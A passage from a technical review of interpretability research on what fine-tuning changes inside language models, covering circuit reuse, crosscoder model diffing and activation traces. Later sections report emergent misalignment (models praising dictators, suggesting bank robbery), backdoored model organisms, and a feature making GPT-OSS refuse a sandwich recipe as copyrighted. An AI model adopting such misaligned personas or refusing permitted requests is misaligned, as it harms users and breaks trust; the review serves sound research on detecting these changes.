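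Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly rewires existing components into a new circuit. However, some of the gap between edge changes and node changes may come from how these changes are counted. A node can have many edges and can remain in the circuit even if most of them change. Random changes among edges near the cutoff would therefore affect the edge count more than the node count.

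The circuit found before fine-tuning may also not be a mechanism for doing arithmetic at all. Its faithfulness was at least 77%, but faithfulness here means reproducing the base model's outputs, most of which were wrong. Fine-tuning may therefore have replaced this circuit without discarding an existing ability.

A second experiment gives better evidence that the changed edges matter. The researchers trained the model again with LoRA, giving a higher rank, and so more trainable parameters, to the five layers whose edges had changed most. Accuracy on number sequences reached 92.2%, compared with 81.7% when five random layers got the higher rank. On addition and subtraction with numbers up to 300, accuracy was 82.7%, compared with 77.5% for the random layers.

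New circuits may also combine parts of simpler ones. Wang and colleagues tested two-step problems such as (61 − 45) × 45, of which the base model solved only 0.9%. They merged the circuit for addition and subtraction with the circuit for multiplication and division. The merged circuit and the two-step circuit had 69 of their 100 highest-scoring edges in common. The two simpler circuits had 51 in common with each other, so some of this overlap probably comes from edges that all the arithmetic tasks use.

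### Predicting a circuit before training

Wang and colleagues had to fine-tune the model once before they could choose the right layers. Other methods use only the base model to choose which weights to train. *Navigating by Old Maps* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is unreliable because a circuit found in the current weights can't be used to predict how training will change it.

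In *Beyond Static Interpretability*, Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026) listed the 50 most important components of Mistral-7B before and after full fine-tuning, using four tasks common in circuit research, such as choosing the right pronoun. Only 18–24% of the components were on both lists. When they ranked individual neurons instead, the overlap was 20–26%.

Their method predicts the later list from a brief trial run. They train the model once on 1% of the data, at a hundredth of the usual learning rate, and record the change in the weights, Δθ. They then assume that full training will continue in roughly the same direction:

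E(θ*) ≈ E(θ) + ½ [S(θ) + S(θ + KΔθ)] · KΔθ

E is a component's importance score, θ the base model's weights and θ* the weights after full training. S measures how quickly the score changes as the weights change, and K is how many times further full training is expected to go than the trial run. The formula averages the rates of change at the start and end of the path and multiplies that average by the distance. Since nobody knows K in advance, the researchers average the results for ten values of K.

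The predicted lists shared 28–36% of their entries with the real ones. This is an improvement, but they still missed about two thirds of the components that mattered after training. Some of the mismatch could be noise, and comparing two separately fine-tuned copies of the model would show how much.

The predictions were still useful for deciding where to place LoRA's trainable numbers. On arithmetic, using the predictions gave 100% accuracy, compared with 83.5% using the base model's circuit and 99.6% using the circuit found after the trial run, without extrapolation. Most of the benefit on these problems therefore came from the trial run, although extrapolation helped more on harder arithmetic.

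The best values of K, which sets how far to extrapolate the weights, depended on how well the base model already did the task. Predictions worked well with K between 10 and 80 when starting accuracy was near zero, but K had to be between 0 and 10 when the model already did better. Chen and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model needs larger changes when it lacks most of the mechanism. This evidence is indirect because K does not measure how much of the circuit changes.

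### From left-to-right writing to filling gaps

Developers can turn an autoregressive model into a masked diffusion model by training it further, which takes less compute than training a new model from scratch. An autoregressive model, the usual kind, generates text from left to right. A masked diffusion model starts with blanks and fills them in over several steps, using the text on both sides of each blank.

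*Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo, 2026) studies two conversions of autoregressive models into masked diffusion models, from Qwen2.5-7B to Dream and from Llama-2-7B to DiffuLLaMA. Two of the tasks depend mainly on the text before the answer. One is to complete a sentence such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to" with the right name, and the other is to give a year later than one in the prompt. The remaining tasks depend on the text as a whole. They are filling in a missing phrase and solving Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle in which a series of operations has to end at a target number.

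For each model and task, they used EAP-IG to select the 1,000 most important edges. They measured the overlap between two models as the number of edges in both sets divided by the number in either. They also calculated the average depth of the important components:

average depth = Σ l·A_l / Σ A_l

where l is the layer number and A_l the total importance score in that layer. In the table, arrows go from the original model to the converted one.

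| Task | Edge overlap, Qwen | Edge overlap, Llama | Average depth, Qwen | Average depth, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right name | 0.193 | 0.088 | 17.5 → 20.4 | 18.2 → 19.8 |
| Later year | 0.290 | 0.054 | 18.7 → 14.4 | 17.3 → 11.7 |
| Countdown | 0.008 | 0.032 | 16.5 → 4.8 | 17.1 → 5.3 |
| Missing phrase | 0.225 | 0.018 | 13.7 → 3.8 | 13.1 → 3.9 |

An overlap of 0.008 means the two sets of 1,000 edges share only about 16. On Countdown and the missing-phrase task, the important computation moved about 9 to 12 layers earlier in both pairs of models. It moved 4 to 6 layers earlier on the year task and slightly later on the name task. Resampling the prompts hardly changed this pattern.

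Kong and colleagues conclude that whether conversion preserves or reorganises the inherited computation depends on the task. The depth measurements support this well, but the edge overlaps support it less consistently. In the Qwen pair, the missing-phrase task kept more edges than the name task, even though the name task was supposed to be among the better preserved. In the Llama pair, overlap was below 0.1 on every task.

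One advantage over the arithmetic study is that Kong and colleagues analysed only problems that both models in a pair had solved. For Countdown, these were only about 20% of the problems, so the circuits may apply only to the easier ones. Conversion also changes the training data, the objective and the way the model reads text together, so the experiment can't show which of these caused the shift.

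### How reliable circuits are

All of these comparisons assume that a circuit describes how a model does one task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) tested this assumption on six tasks and five models. For each task, Li and Subramani found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples by keeping the highest-scoring 10% of nodes. They defined the task's circuit as the nodes that appeared in at least half of these circuits.

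A circuit is consistent if the same nodes recur across examples. It is specific if disabling it hurts performance on its own task more than disabling another task's circuit does. The table gives the results with EAP-IG.

| Type of node | Share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit (median) | Extra accuracy lost from disabling the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP layers | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
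| Single MLP neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

Circuits made of whole heads and layers were consistent across examples but barely specific to their task, since disabling another task's circuit did about as much damage as disabling the task's own. Neuron circuits were specific, but few of the same neurons recurred across examples. In one model, the researchers also built circuits from sparse autoencoder features, which were as specific as the neuron circuits but only slightly more consistent.

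The circuits depended more on the method used to find them than on the task. Circuits found by two methods for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of which were MLP layers. Li and Subramani suggest that these layers do general work that almost any task needs.

If most tasks share many of the same nodes, those nodes would probably appear in the circuit before and after fine-tuning, whatever the model had learned. The stability of the nodes in the arithmetic study is therefore poor evidence that fine-tuning reused a mechanism for arithmetic.

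The box study holds up better. Prakash and colleagues left all the MLP layers on, so the shared MLP layers can't explain why their 72 heads scored so well. They also tested what information the heads carry, which a simple overlap score does not measure. But their comparison with random heads was lenient. A stricter test would use heads from the circuit of an unrelated task.

### When fine-tuning seems to reuse a circuit

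These studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Prakash and colleagues tested whether the old circuit still works in the new model, while most of the later studies compared lists of the most important parts. An old circuit can keep working even if fine-tuning adds so many useful parts that the lists no longer match. In Goat, the old heads had a faithfulness of 0.89 but made up at most 41% of Goat's own circuit (72 of 175 heads). The old circuit in Mistral-7B could therefore still work despite the low overlap.

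The base model's starting ability probably matters most. Llama-7B was already fairly good at the box task and kept its circuit, whereas Pythia did badly at arithmetic and its connections changed markedly. The values of K in Mistral-7B fit this pattern. But the fine-tuned Llama models, Goat and FLoat, improved at the box task without training on it, while Pythia trained directly on the test problems. Direct training might change a circuit more, even when starting ability is the same. It would be fairer to train one model directly on tasks with a range of starting accuracies and apply both kinds of test to each.

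A model also seems more likely to reuse its circuits when the new training lets it compute answers in much the same order as before. Conversion to masked diffusion shifted computation most on tasks where the answer depends on the whole text. A training method that keeps the model close to its starting point may also help, as DPO appears to do, and reinforcement learning might preserve circuits for the same reason.

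How pretraining arranges a model's circuits can determine whether fine-tuning affects only its intended target. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) studies models pretrained on two copying tasks and then trained to refuse one of them. When the pretraining mix was balanced, activation patching pointed to one component that served both tasks. When it was imbalanced, the tasks relied more on different components. The more the circuits overlapped, the more the models also refused the task they were still supposed to do.

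## Finding the features that chat training adds or changes

A circuit comparison begins with a chosen task, so it can miss changes that the task doesn't involve. Chat training, which turns a base model into an assistant, changes many things at once. The model starts to answer questions instead of continuing them, declines some requests and describes itself as an AI. Researchers compare the features of the base and chat models to find such changes without guessing where they are.

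Training a separate sparse autoencoder on the base model and the chat model, then comparing the two dictionaries of features, would turn up many differences that have nothing to do with chat training. This is because autoencoders can learn different features even from the same model. Two autoencoders trained on Llama 3 8B from different random starting points had only about 30% of their features in common.

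### One dictionary for two models

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, avoided this problem with a crosscoder, a kind of sparse autoencoder that learns a single dictionary for both models. Both models read the same text, and the crosscoder takes their activations at the same layer, h_b from the base model and h_c from the chat model. From this pair it computes one strength, fⱼ, for each dictionary entry. Each entry has two decoder vectors, bⱼ for the base model and cⱼ for the chat model. Leaving out constant terms, the rebuilt activations are

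ĥ_b = Σ fⱼ bⱼ

ĥ_c = Σ fⱼ cⱼ

and training minimises

‖h_b − ĥ_b‖² + ‖h_c − ĥ_c‖² + λ Σ fⱼ (‖bⱼ‖ + ‖cⱼ‖)

The last term is an L1 penalty on each entry, proportional to the entry's strength and to the sum of the lengths of its two decoder vectors. If the lengths are 1 and 0.1, their sum is 1.1. Treating the two as one long vector would give √(1² + 0.1²) ≈ 1.005, so the short vector would add almost nothing to the penalty. Adding the lengths pushes short vectors towards zero, which produces entries that belong to only one model.

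A simple score then sorts the entries:

Δ = ½ [ (‖cⱼ‖ − ‖bⱼ‖) / max(‖cⱼ‖, ‖bⱼ‖) + 1 ]

The score is 0 if only the base model uses the entry, 1 if only the chat model does, and 0.5 if the two decoder vectors are equally long. Researchers usually call an entry base-only if its score is below 0.1, chat-only if it is above 0.9, and shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million entries on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The entries fell clearly into three groups: those shared by both models, and between 4,000 and 5,000 specific to each. The decoder vectors of the shared entries nearly always pointed in the same direction in both models, but a few thousand did not, and the researchers suspect that the fine-tuned model uses those concepts in a new way. By this measure, fine-tuning preserved about 99% of the dictionary.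 But most of the model-specific entries had no obvious meaning, which casts doubt on whether they represent concepts that fine-tuning added.

In a follow-up from the same company, *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that model-specific entries fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and often on unrelated kinds of text. They reproduced the effect with artificial activations whose true features they knew, but only when the dictionary had too few entries to represent every feature. A shared entry reduces the error for both models, so an entry that serves only one has to fire more often to reduce the total error as much, and it ends up mixing several concepts.

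The crosscoder also had nearly equal numbers of entries specific to each model, with similar themes. That is odd if chat training mainly adds concepts. One possible explanation is that training slightly changes when a concept is active, and the crosscoder then lists it twice, once for each model.

### How an old concept can look new

*Robustly identifying concepts introduced during chat fine-tuning using crosscoders* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) traces much of the problem to two ways the L1 penalty can make a shared concept look new.

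They call one of these complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.25 in the base model, fⱼ is 1 and λ is 0.6. Rebuilding the base model's share in full adds a penalty of 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15, while leaving it out adds an error of only 0.25² = 0.0625. Rebuilding part of it also gives a total above 0.0625, so training shrinks the base decoder vector to zero. For the chat model, leaving the concept out would add an error of 1, whereas a decoder vector of length 0.7 brings the total error and penalty to 0.3² + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.51. The entry ends up with Δ = 1, as if chat training had introduced the concept.

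The other is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder splits a concept into two entries. Suppose the concept is identical in both models, with decoder vectors of length 1 and a strength of 2. A single shared entry has a penalty of 2 × (1 + 1) = 4, before multiplying by λ. A base-only entry and a chat-only entry together have the same penalty, 2 × (1 + 0) + 2 × (0 + 1) = 4, and rebuild the activations equally well. The loss therefore doesn't favor the shared entry, even though it correctly shows that both models have the concept.

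Among the entries that a standard crosscoder labelled as model-specific, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs in which a base-only entry and a chat-only entry pointed in almost the same direction. In about 60% of these pairs, the two entries fired mainly in different contexts, which suggests that both models have the concept but use it on different occasions.

To detect both problems, they developed a check called latent scaling. It takes an entry's chat decoder vector c and finds the multiple β that best fits a set of target vectors yᵢ:

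β = Σ f(xᵢ) (c · yᵢ) / (‖c‖² Σ f(xᵢ)²)

Here f(xᵢ) is the entry's strength on text xᵢ. The researchers compute β for each model and take the ratio

ν = β_base / β_chat

which should be near 0 for a concept found only in the chat model and near 1 for a shared one. To look for shrinkage, they use as targets whatever the other entries leave unexplained. In the example above, β is 0.25/0.7 for the base model and 1/0.7 for the chat model, so ν is 0.25. To look for decoupling, they use the rebuilt activations, where a twin entry would show up. They count an entry as truly chat-specific if ν is below 0.2 on the first test and below 0.5 on the second, so the example fails.

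### What survives in Gemma

To fix this, they replace the L1 penalty with a rule called BatchTopK. For a batch of n activation pairs, the crosscoder keeps the n × k strongest entries across the whole batch and sets the rest to zero. Each active entry takes one of these n × k places whatever its size, so shrinking a useful base decoder vector no longer helps. Splitting a concept also becomes wasteful, because it uses two places where one would do.

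Minder and colleagues trained both versions on the middle layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B and its chat model. Each dictionary had 73,728 entries, and k was 100.

| Type of entry | Score Δ | With L1 penalty | With BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-only | 0–0.1 | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 0.4–0.6 | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Chat-only | 0.9–1 | 3,176 | 134 |

Most of the 3,176 apparently new entries in the L1 version failed latent scaling, while almost all of the 134 in the BatchTopK version passed. The cut-off at 0.9 is a convention, so 134 is not a full count of what chat training changed. More of the 3,176 highest-scoring BatchTopK entries passed than of the 3,176 L1 entries. Two Llama models, with 1 and 8 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

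The 134 entries are mostly easy to interpret. One fires when the user states something false, and another when the user asks about the model's own experiences, as in "When were you scared?" Others respond to jokes, requests for a summary, or the length of answer the user wants. Several concern refusal and are surprisingly specialised. One fires on "How to build a bomb?" but not on a hostile remark about French people, and another does the reverse.

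Minder and colleagues tested whether these two refusal entries affect what the model writes by adding each entry's direction to the chat model's activations while it read "How do I make cheese?" The first made the model decline, saying that cheese-making is complex and needs safety precautions. The second made it warn about harmful stereotypes. Both times, the model then explained how to make cheese.

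Many chat-only entries fire on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's, and 40% of them fire mainly on these markers. Special processing at such markers is of little use to a base model, so they are a natural place for chat training to put new information.

### How much of the behaviour the entries explain

A real feature can still have little effect on the model's output. To measure how much the dictionary explains, Minder and colleagues took the base model's activations at the middle layer, added the contributions of chosen entries, and ran the result through the rest of the chat model. They then compared the resulting next-token predictions with those of the unaltered chat model, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical.

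Adding all the entries, including shared ones, closed 59% of the gap over whole responses and 78% over the first nine tokens tested, where the two models differ most. To see what the chat-specific entries contribute, the researchers ranked the top 3,176 BatchTopK entries by score. The higher-scoring half closed 50% of the gap in the opening tokens, and the lower half only 6%. The score did not identify the more useful entries in the L1 crosscoder, where the lower half did slightly better than the upper half.

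About 1,600 entries, or 2% of the dictionary, account for half of the difference in how a response begins. This is decent evidence that BatchTopK picks out changes that matter. But for whole responses, the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to rebuild closed the gap about as well as the part it did rebuild, so much of what chat training changed is missing from the dictionary. Copying the chat model's activations only at the turn markers, without using the dictionary, did as well as the higher-scoring half or slightly better.

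Members of the same team later became less sure that crosscoders are the right tool. BatchTopK still favours shared entries, because an entry that lowers the error by 0.6 in each model beats one that lowers it by 1 in the chat model alone. In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (2025), they trained an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the difference between the two models' activations. It closed 88% of the gap, compared with 60% for the crosscoder, and found many more chat-specific entries.

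The same post describes an experiment that replaced Gemma's base layers with chat layers a few at a time. Halfway through, the model followed instructions, but when asked who had trained it, it named ChatGPT and OpenAI. It correctly named Google only once the replacement had passed layers 20 to 25. The researchers guess that the chat layers had supplied the idea of being a chatbot, and the remaining base layers filled in the most famous chatbot from the pretraining data.

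### Reusing the base model's dictionary

Another way to look for new features is to train a dictionary on the base model alone and apply it to the chat model. If chat training had replaced the base model's features, this dictionary should reconstruct the chat model's activations poorly.

Kissane and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*, found that an autoencoder trained on a base model usually rebuilds the chat model's activations well. They replaced a middle layer's activations in the chat versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B with the versions rebuilt by the base model's autoencoder. The chat models predicted text about as well as they did with an autoencoder trained on the chat model itself. The two autoencoders differed more in how accurately they rebuilt the activations. In Mistral, the base model's autoencoder explained 61% of the variation in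 the activations, while the chat model's explained 69%. The researchers also had to leave out unusually large activations, less than 1% of the total, that neither model's autoencoder could handle in the other model.

The exception was the first version of Gemma 2B, whose weights had changed more than usual in chat training. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* reports the same contrast for other kinds of fine-tuning. A version of Mistral-7B trained on mathematics had activations with an average cosine similarity of 0.96 to the original's, and the old dictionary still worked. For a version of Gemma 2B trained on Python code, the similarity was 0.67 and the dictionary worked badly, although some features still seemed to carry over. That Gemma model had already been through chat training, so the two cases aren't quite comparable.

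If the old dictionary fails to transfer, that doesn't show that the fine-tuned model has new concepts. Like a probe trained before fine-tuning, the dictionary also fails if the existing concepts have only moved to different directions. Successful transfer doesn't rule out new concepts either, because common features account for most of the reconstruction score. A dictionary could score well while missing a rare feature that controls refusals.

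### Small changes and unrelated models

Rare features are a particular problem after narrow fine-tuning, where a model learns one false fact or one bad habit. The change is small, so a crosscoder loses little by ignoring it. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, add a term to the loss that rewards the crosscoder for predicting the difference between the two models. If h_o and h_t are the activations of the original and the fine-tuned model, and oⱼ and tⱼ their decoder vectors, the term is

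‖(h_t − h_o) − Σ fⱼ (tⱼ − oⱼ)‖²

where the sum leaves out the 20% of entries reserved for shared concepts. These can't absorb the difference, so the other entries have to explain it. Part of the training text consists of answers that the two models wrote to general prompts, which makes the effects of fine-tuning more frequent in the data.

The researchers tried this on ten models with known quirks. One gave 450°F as the temperature bakers recommend for cakes, one gave hints about a secret word, and others gave dangerous advice. For each model, they took the three entries most specific to fine-tuning and tested them by steering, which means adding or subtracting an entry's direction while the model writes. They found a relevant entry in every model. A crosscoder with designated shared entries, an idea from Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, succeeded on six of the models, and plain BatchTopK crosscoders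 on four. A simpler method, in which an AI agent examines the raw differences in activations and questions the model, did about as well in most cases.

Some of the ten successes are less convincing than others. Steering had weak and inconsistent effects on a model trained to prefer cats. The same steering applied to the original model brought out affection for animals in general, including dogs and elephants.

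A method built to find small differences might also find differences that aren't there. When Kassem and colleagues compared two identical copies of a Llama model, every non-shared entry scored between 0.492 and 0.506 on a scale where 0.5 means equal use. This is reassuring, but the test is easy because identical models have identical activations. A harder test would use a placebo model trained on harmless text, as Ciaperoni and colleagues did.

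Kassem and colleagues also steered the original models, which had been through chat training but not the narrow fine-tuning. The cake direction made an original model endorse the false claim about 450°F, and the dangerous-advice direction made one give dangerous advice. Kassem and colleagues conclude that giving dangerous advice was a capability the original model already had but didn't normally use. That is plausible because bad advice is common on the internet, but the same explanation is less plausible for an invented fact about baking. Successful steering shows that the later layers of the original model can respond to a direction, but not that the model ever produced that direction itself.

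Crosscoders can also compare models that have no common ancestor. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) built a version for models with different architectures. Its dictionary has one section for each model and a third section for shared concepts. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) describes the results. In Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, the tool found a feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party that Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lacked. Suppressing it let Qwen discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, and amplifying it produced strongly pro-government statements. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the tool found a feature for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. Amplifying that feature made the model refuse to share a peanut butter and jelly sandwich recipe because it treated the recipe as copyrighted.

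The Llama model had its own feature for American superiority. Amplifying it made the model assert that superiority, but suppressing it had no notable effect, so the feature probably has little influence on the model's normal answers. Across five runs, the tool found the Communist Party feature every time and the American one four times. It also flags thousands of features per comparison, and perhaps only a small fraction of them matter.

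Anthropic acknowledges that the tool can't tell where a feature came from, which is a more basic limit for studying fine-tuning. Qwen and Llama differ in both pretraining and chat training, and either difference could have produced the Communist Party feature. The tool also reserves a section for each model, so the entries there are exclusive by design. Researchers need a check like latent scaling before concluding that the other model lacks the concept.

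### What would show that a feature is new

The number of new concepts depends heavily on how one counts. In *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues trained their own L1 crosscoder on the same layer of the same two Gemma models, with 16,384 entries and without Gemma's usual turn markers. Minder and colleagues counted 265 of those entries as chat-only. That is 1.6% of the dictionary, compared with 4.3% of the larger L1 dictionary and 0.2% of the BatchTopK one, even though all three were trained on the same models.

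Even the 134 entries that survived in Gemma may not be new concepts. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish a concept that chat training created from an old one that now fires in new places. Latent scaling doesn't settle this, because it only uses texts on which the entry fires. For example, several of the 134 entries concern refusal, yet Minder and colleagues cite an earlier report by Kissane and others titled *Base LLMs refuse too*. A base model might well represent refusal when a character in a novel turns down a request, but not when it reads a question about bombs.

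To show that a feature is new, researchers would therefore need to search for it in the base model, using the texts most likely to evoke the concept and methods that can find it even if its direction has rotated. Following the feature through training would also help. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, starts from a dictionary trained on the original model and fine-tunes it to fit the new one, so researchers can see which old entry a changed feature came from. A strong candidate for a new feature would have no precursor in the base model and would appear in repeated runs but not after placebo training, and removing it would abolish the new behaviour.

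The methods also need testing on models where researchers know what fine-tuning changed. The ten models in the Delta-Crosscoder study can be used to test whether a method finds a planted change. To test claims that a feature is new, researchers would have to fine-tune models to use concepts the models are known to have already, and count how often the method reports those concepts as new.

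## What training on narrow data changes inside a model

Researchers can make a known change to a model by fine-tuning it on narrow data, such as thousands of documents that repeat the same false facts about baking. They call the result a model organism, after the animals that biologists study in place of humans. Most model organisms start from a finished chat model, so researchers compare them with that chat model rather than with the base model.

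Narrow training can change how a model answers questions unrelated to the training data. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that training meant to give a model good values often changes its behaviour only in situations like the ones it trained on.

### A trace on unrelated text

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, turned from crosscoders to a much simpler comparison. They ran the original and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 passages of web text and recorded the middle layer's activations for the first five tokens. At each position they averaged the difference between the two models:

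δ = average of (h_t − h_o)

where h_t is the fine-tuned model's activation and h_o the original's. The passages have little in common, so the average keeps mainly what fine-tuning adds regardless of the text.

They used Patchscope to turn this vector into words. This method inserts a vector into a prompt made of repeated words, and the repetition leads the model to name the concept the vector stands for. For one model, the words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", although it had trained only on sequences of numbers. Those sequences give a model a preference for cats, an effect researchers call subliminal learning. The trace can therefore reflect what a model learned even when the training text never mentions it.

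Steering with the vector also revealed what a model had been trained on. When the researchers steered a model trained on risky financial advice and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began to promote high-growth stocks.

An agent built on GPT-5 then had to work out what each of 33 test models had been trained on. Some versions received the Patchscope words and steered answers, while others received only ordinary answers. Another language model graded the agent's descriptions from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 generally required only the broad topic, and a grade of 4 required specific details.

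| What the agent received | Prompts it could send to both models | Models with a grade of 2 or more | Models with a grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Traces | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Ordinary answers | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The trace reveals the topic of the fine-tuning data far more reliably than the details. It was also still readable when the researchers compared the fine-tuned model with the base model, even though the difference between those two models includes all the changes from chat training.

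Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a constant push towards baking lowers the loss on all of them, and no document penalises the push elsewhere. To test this, they cancelled the push. With d as the trace scaled to length 1, they changed the fine-tuned model's activations to

h̃ = h_t − [(h_t − h_o) · d] d

This resets the component along d to the original model's value and leaves the other components unchanged. In all three models tested, the reset made predictions of the fine-tuning documents worse. In two of them, it made predictions of ordinary web text better, as expected if the push along d were overfitting. The third, a small Gemma model, had changed so much that resetting almost any direction did some damage.

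Adding 4,000 web passages to 40,000 training documents weakened the trace substantially, and with equal amounts of each, no agent averaged above a grade of 2. The mixing also made a small Llama model learn the false facts less well. This effect was smaller in the Qwen and Gemma models, so much of what they had learned did not depend on the trace.

Broad fine-tuning, the kind that produces chat models, left little or no trace. So a constant push towards one topic does not describe fine-tuning in general well, but it may be relevant to the stranger effects of narrow training.

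### From one bad habit to many

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it praised dictators and recommended crimes. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared.

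The breadth of the effect depends on the questions asked. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that the original study found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions, but in 6% on 48 questions the researchers had fixed in advance.

Training on data other than code can have the same effect. In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Good advice in the same fields had no such effect. Versions of GPT-4o without safety training became misaligned to a similar degree, so damage to the model's refusal training can't be the whole explanation.

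Wang and colleagues also trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers, and this model became broadly misaligned too. A reward is a single number and holds much less information than a set of written answers, so they suggest that the training activates something the model already represents. In its reasoning, the model sometimes described itself as having a "bad boy" persona.

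Training very few weights is enough to produce emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes a 2025 study that produced it with a single rank-1 LoRA adapter in models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice. Such an adapter can change the output of the weight matrix it modifies along only one direction, which suggests that the rest of the mechanism was already in the model before fine-tuning.

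### Persona features

Wang and colleagues looked for that machinery by training a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations on pretraining text. Using 44 prompts that might bring out misaligned answers, they measured how much each feature's average activation rose after GPT-4o was trained on bad advice, and selected 1,000 candidates. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each candidate and kept the ten that most strongly produced misalignment.

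The strongest of the ten features was one the researchers labelled "toxic persona". Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The first result is partly due to selection, because the researchers chose the ten features for that effect. The suppression is better evidence, especially since the same features worked in models trained on different kinds of bad advice. The toxic persona feature was more active in every misaligned model they examined, and its activity sometimes rose before the model's answers showed anything wrong.

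Misalignment was also easy to reverse. After training on insecure code, 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress it completely.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) found a similar pattern in four open-weight models. Training on harmful data strengthened features for deception, manipulation, sarcasm and jailbreak personas, and weakened features for safety and for being an assistant. Steering with single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and brought misaligned models close to their original rates. The researchers searched a million web documents for the sources of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. These features could plausibly have come from pretraining, although text that matches a feature is not necessarily the text that created it.

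### Is the persona there beforehand?

If the persona comes from pretraining, separately trained models should share it. Soligo and colleagues (2025) found this in models fine-tuned on different harmful data. The models had similar directions for misalignment, and changing the activations along these directions changed the models' behaviour. Nadaf measured a similarity of 0.90 between such directions across separately trained models, compared with 0.11 by chance.

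Nadaf also looked for the persona in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a model that had not yet been trained on anything harmful. Nadaf ran the same answer through the model twice, first with an opening instruction that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and then with one that described the speaker as careful. Only the instruction changed, so the difference in activations reflects the kind of speaker and not the content of the answer. For each of four fields, Nadaf kept the four directions, out of 5,120, in which this difference was strongest.

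The four sets of persona directions overlapped by 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, where random directions would overlap by less than 0.001. Directions for writing style overlapped even more across fields, by 0.80, but about 82% of what the persona directions had in common lay outside the style directions, which suggests that they didn't just capture style.

Two interventions tested what these directions do:

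- Ordinary fine-tuning on harmful data made 27.7% of answers misaligned. When Nadaf removed the persona directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning, the rate was zero. Removing the same number of random directions made no difference.
- Adding the persona directions to the original model's activations, with no fine-tuning at all, made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. A random vector of the same size had no effect.

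The second result supports the idea that the original model already had what it needed to give misaligned answers. The first is harder to interpret, because removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad habit. The model may have been unable to learn from the harmful data, so it had no bad habit to generalize. The experiments also used a single model that had already had chat training, so they can't show whether the persona came from pretraining.

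*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) provides some evidence about which components are involved. It compares three versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, each fine-tuned on different harmful data. Three of the five most important attention heads were the same in all three versions. Heads that matter for almost any task would also recur, as Li and Subramani's shared components did. But each head's activations in one model could partly replace those in another, which suggests that the head does a similar job in each.

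### Neuron by neuron

Researchers can study single neurons without training an autoencoder, but they had largely given up on this because one neuron often fires on unrelated inputs. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) argue for judging a neuron by what it adds to the residual stream instead of by what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on questions about who wrote one of the Gospels and about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords. Each time, it adds "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

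The companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), compares each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron before fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models had emergent misalignment, subliminal preferences or backdoors (behaviours that appear only after a trigger). Shone and Dunlap conclude that fine-tuning reuses functions neurons acquired in pretraining.

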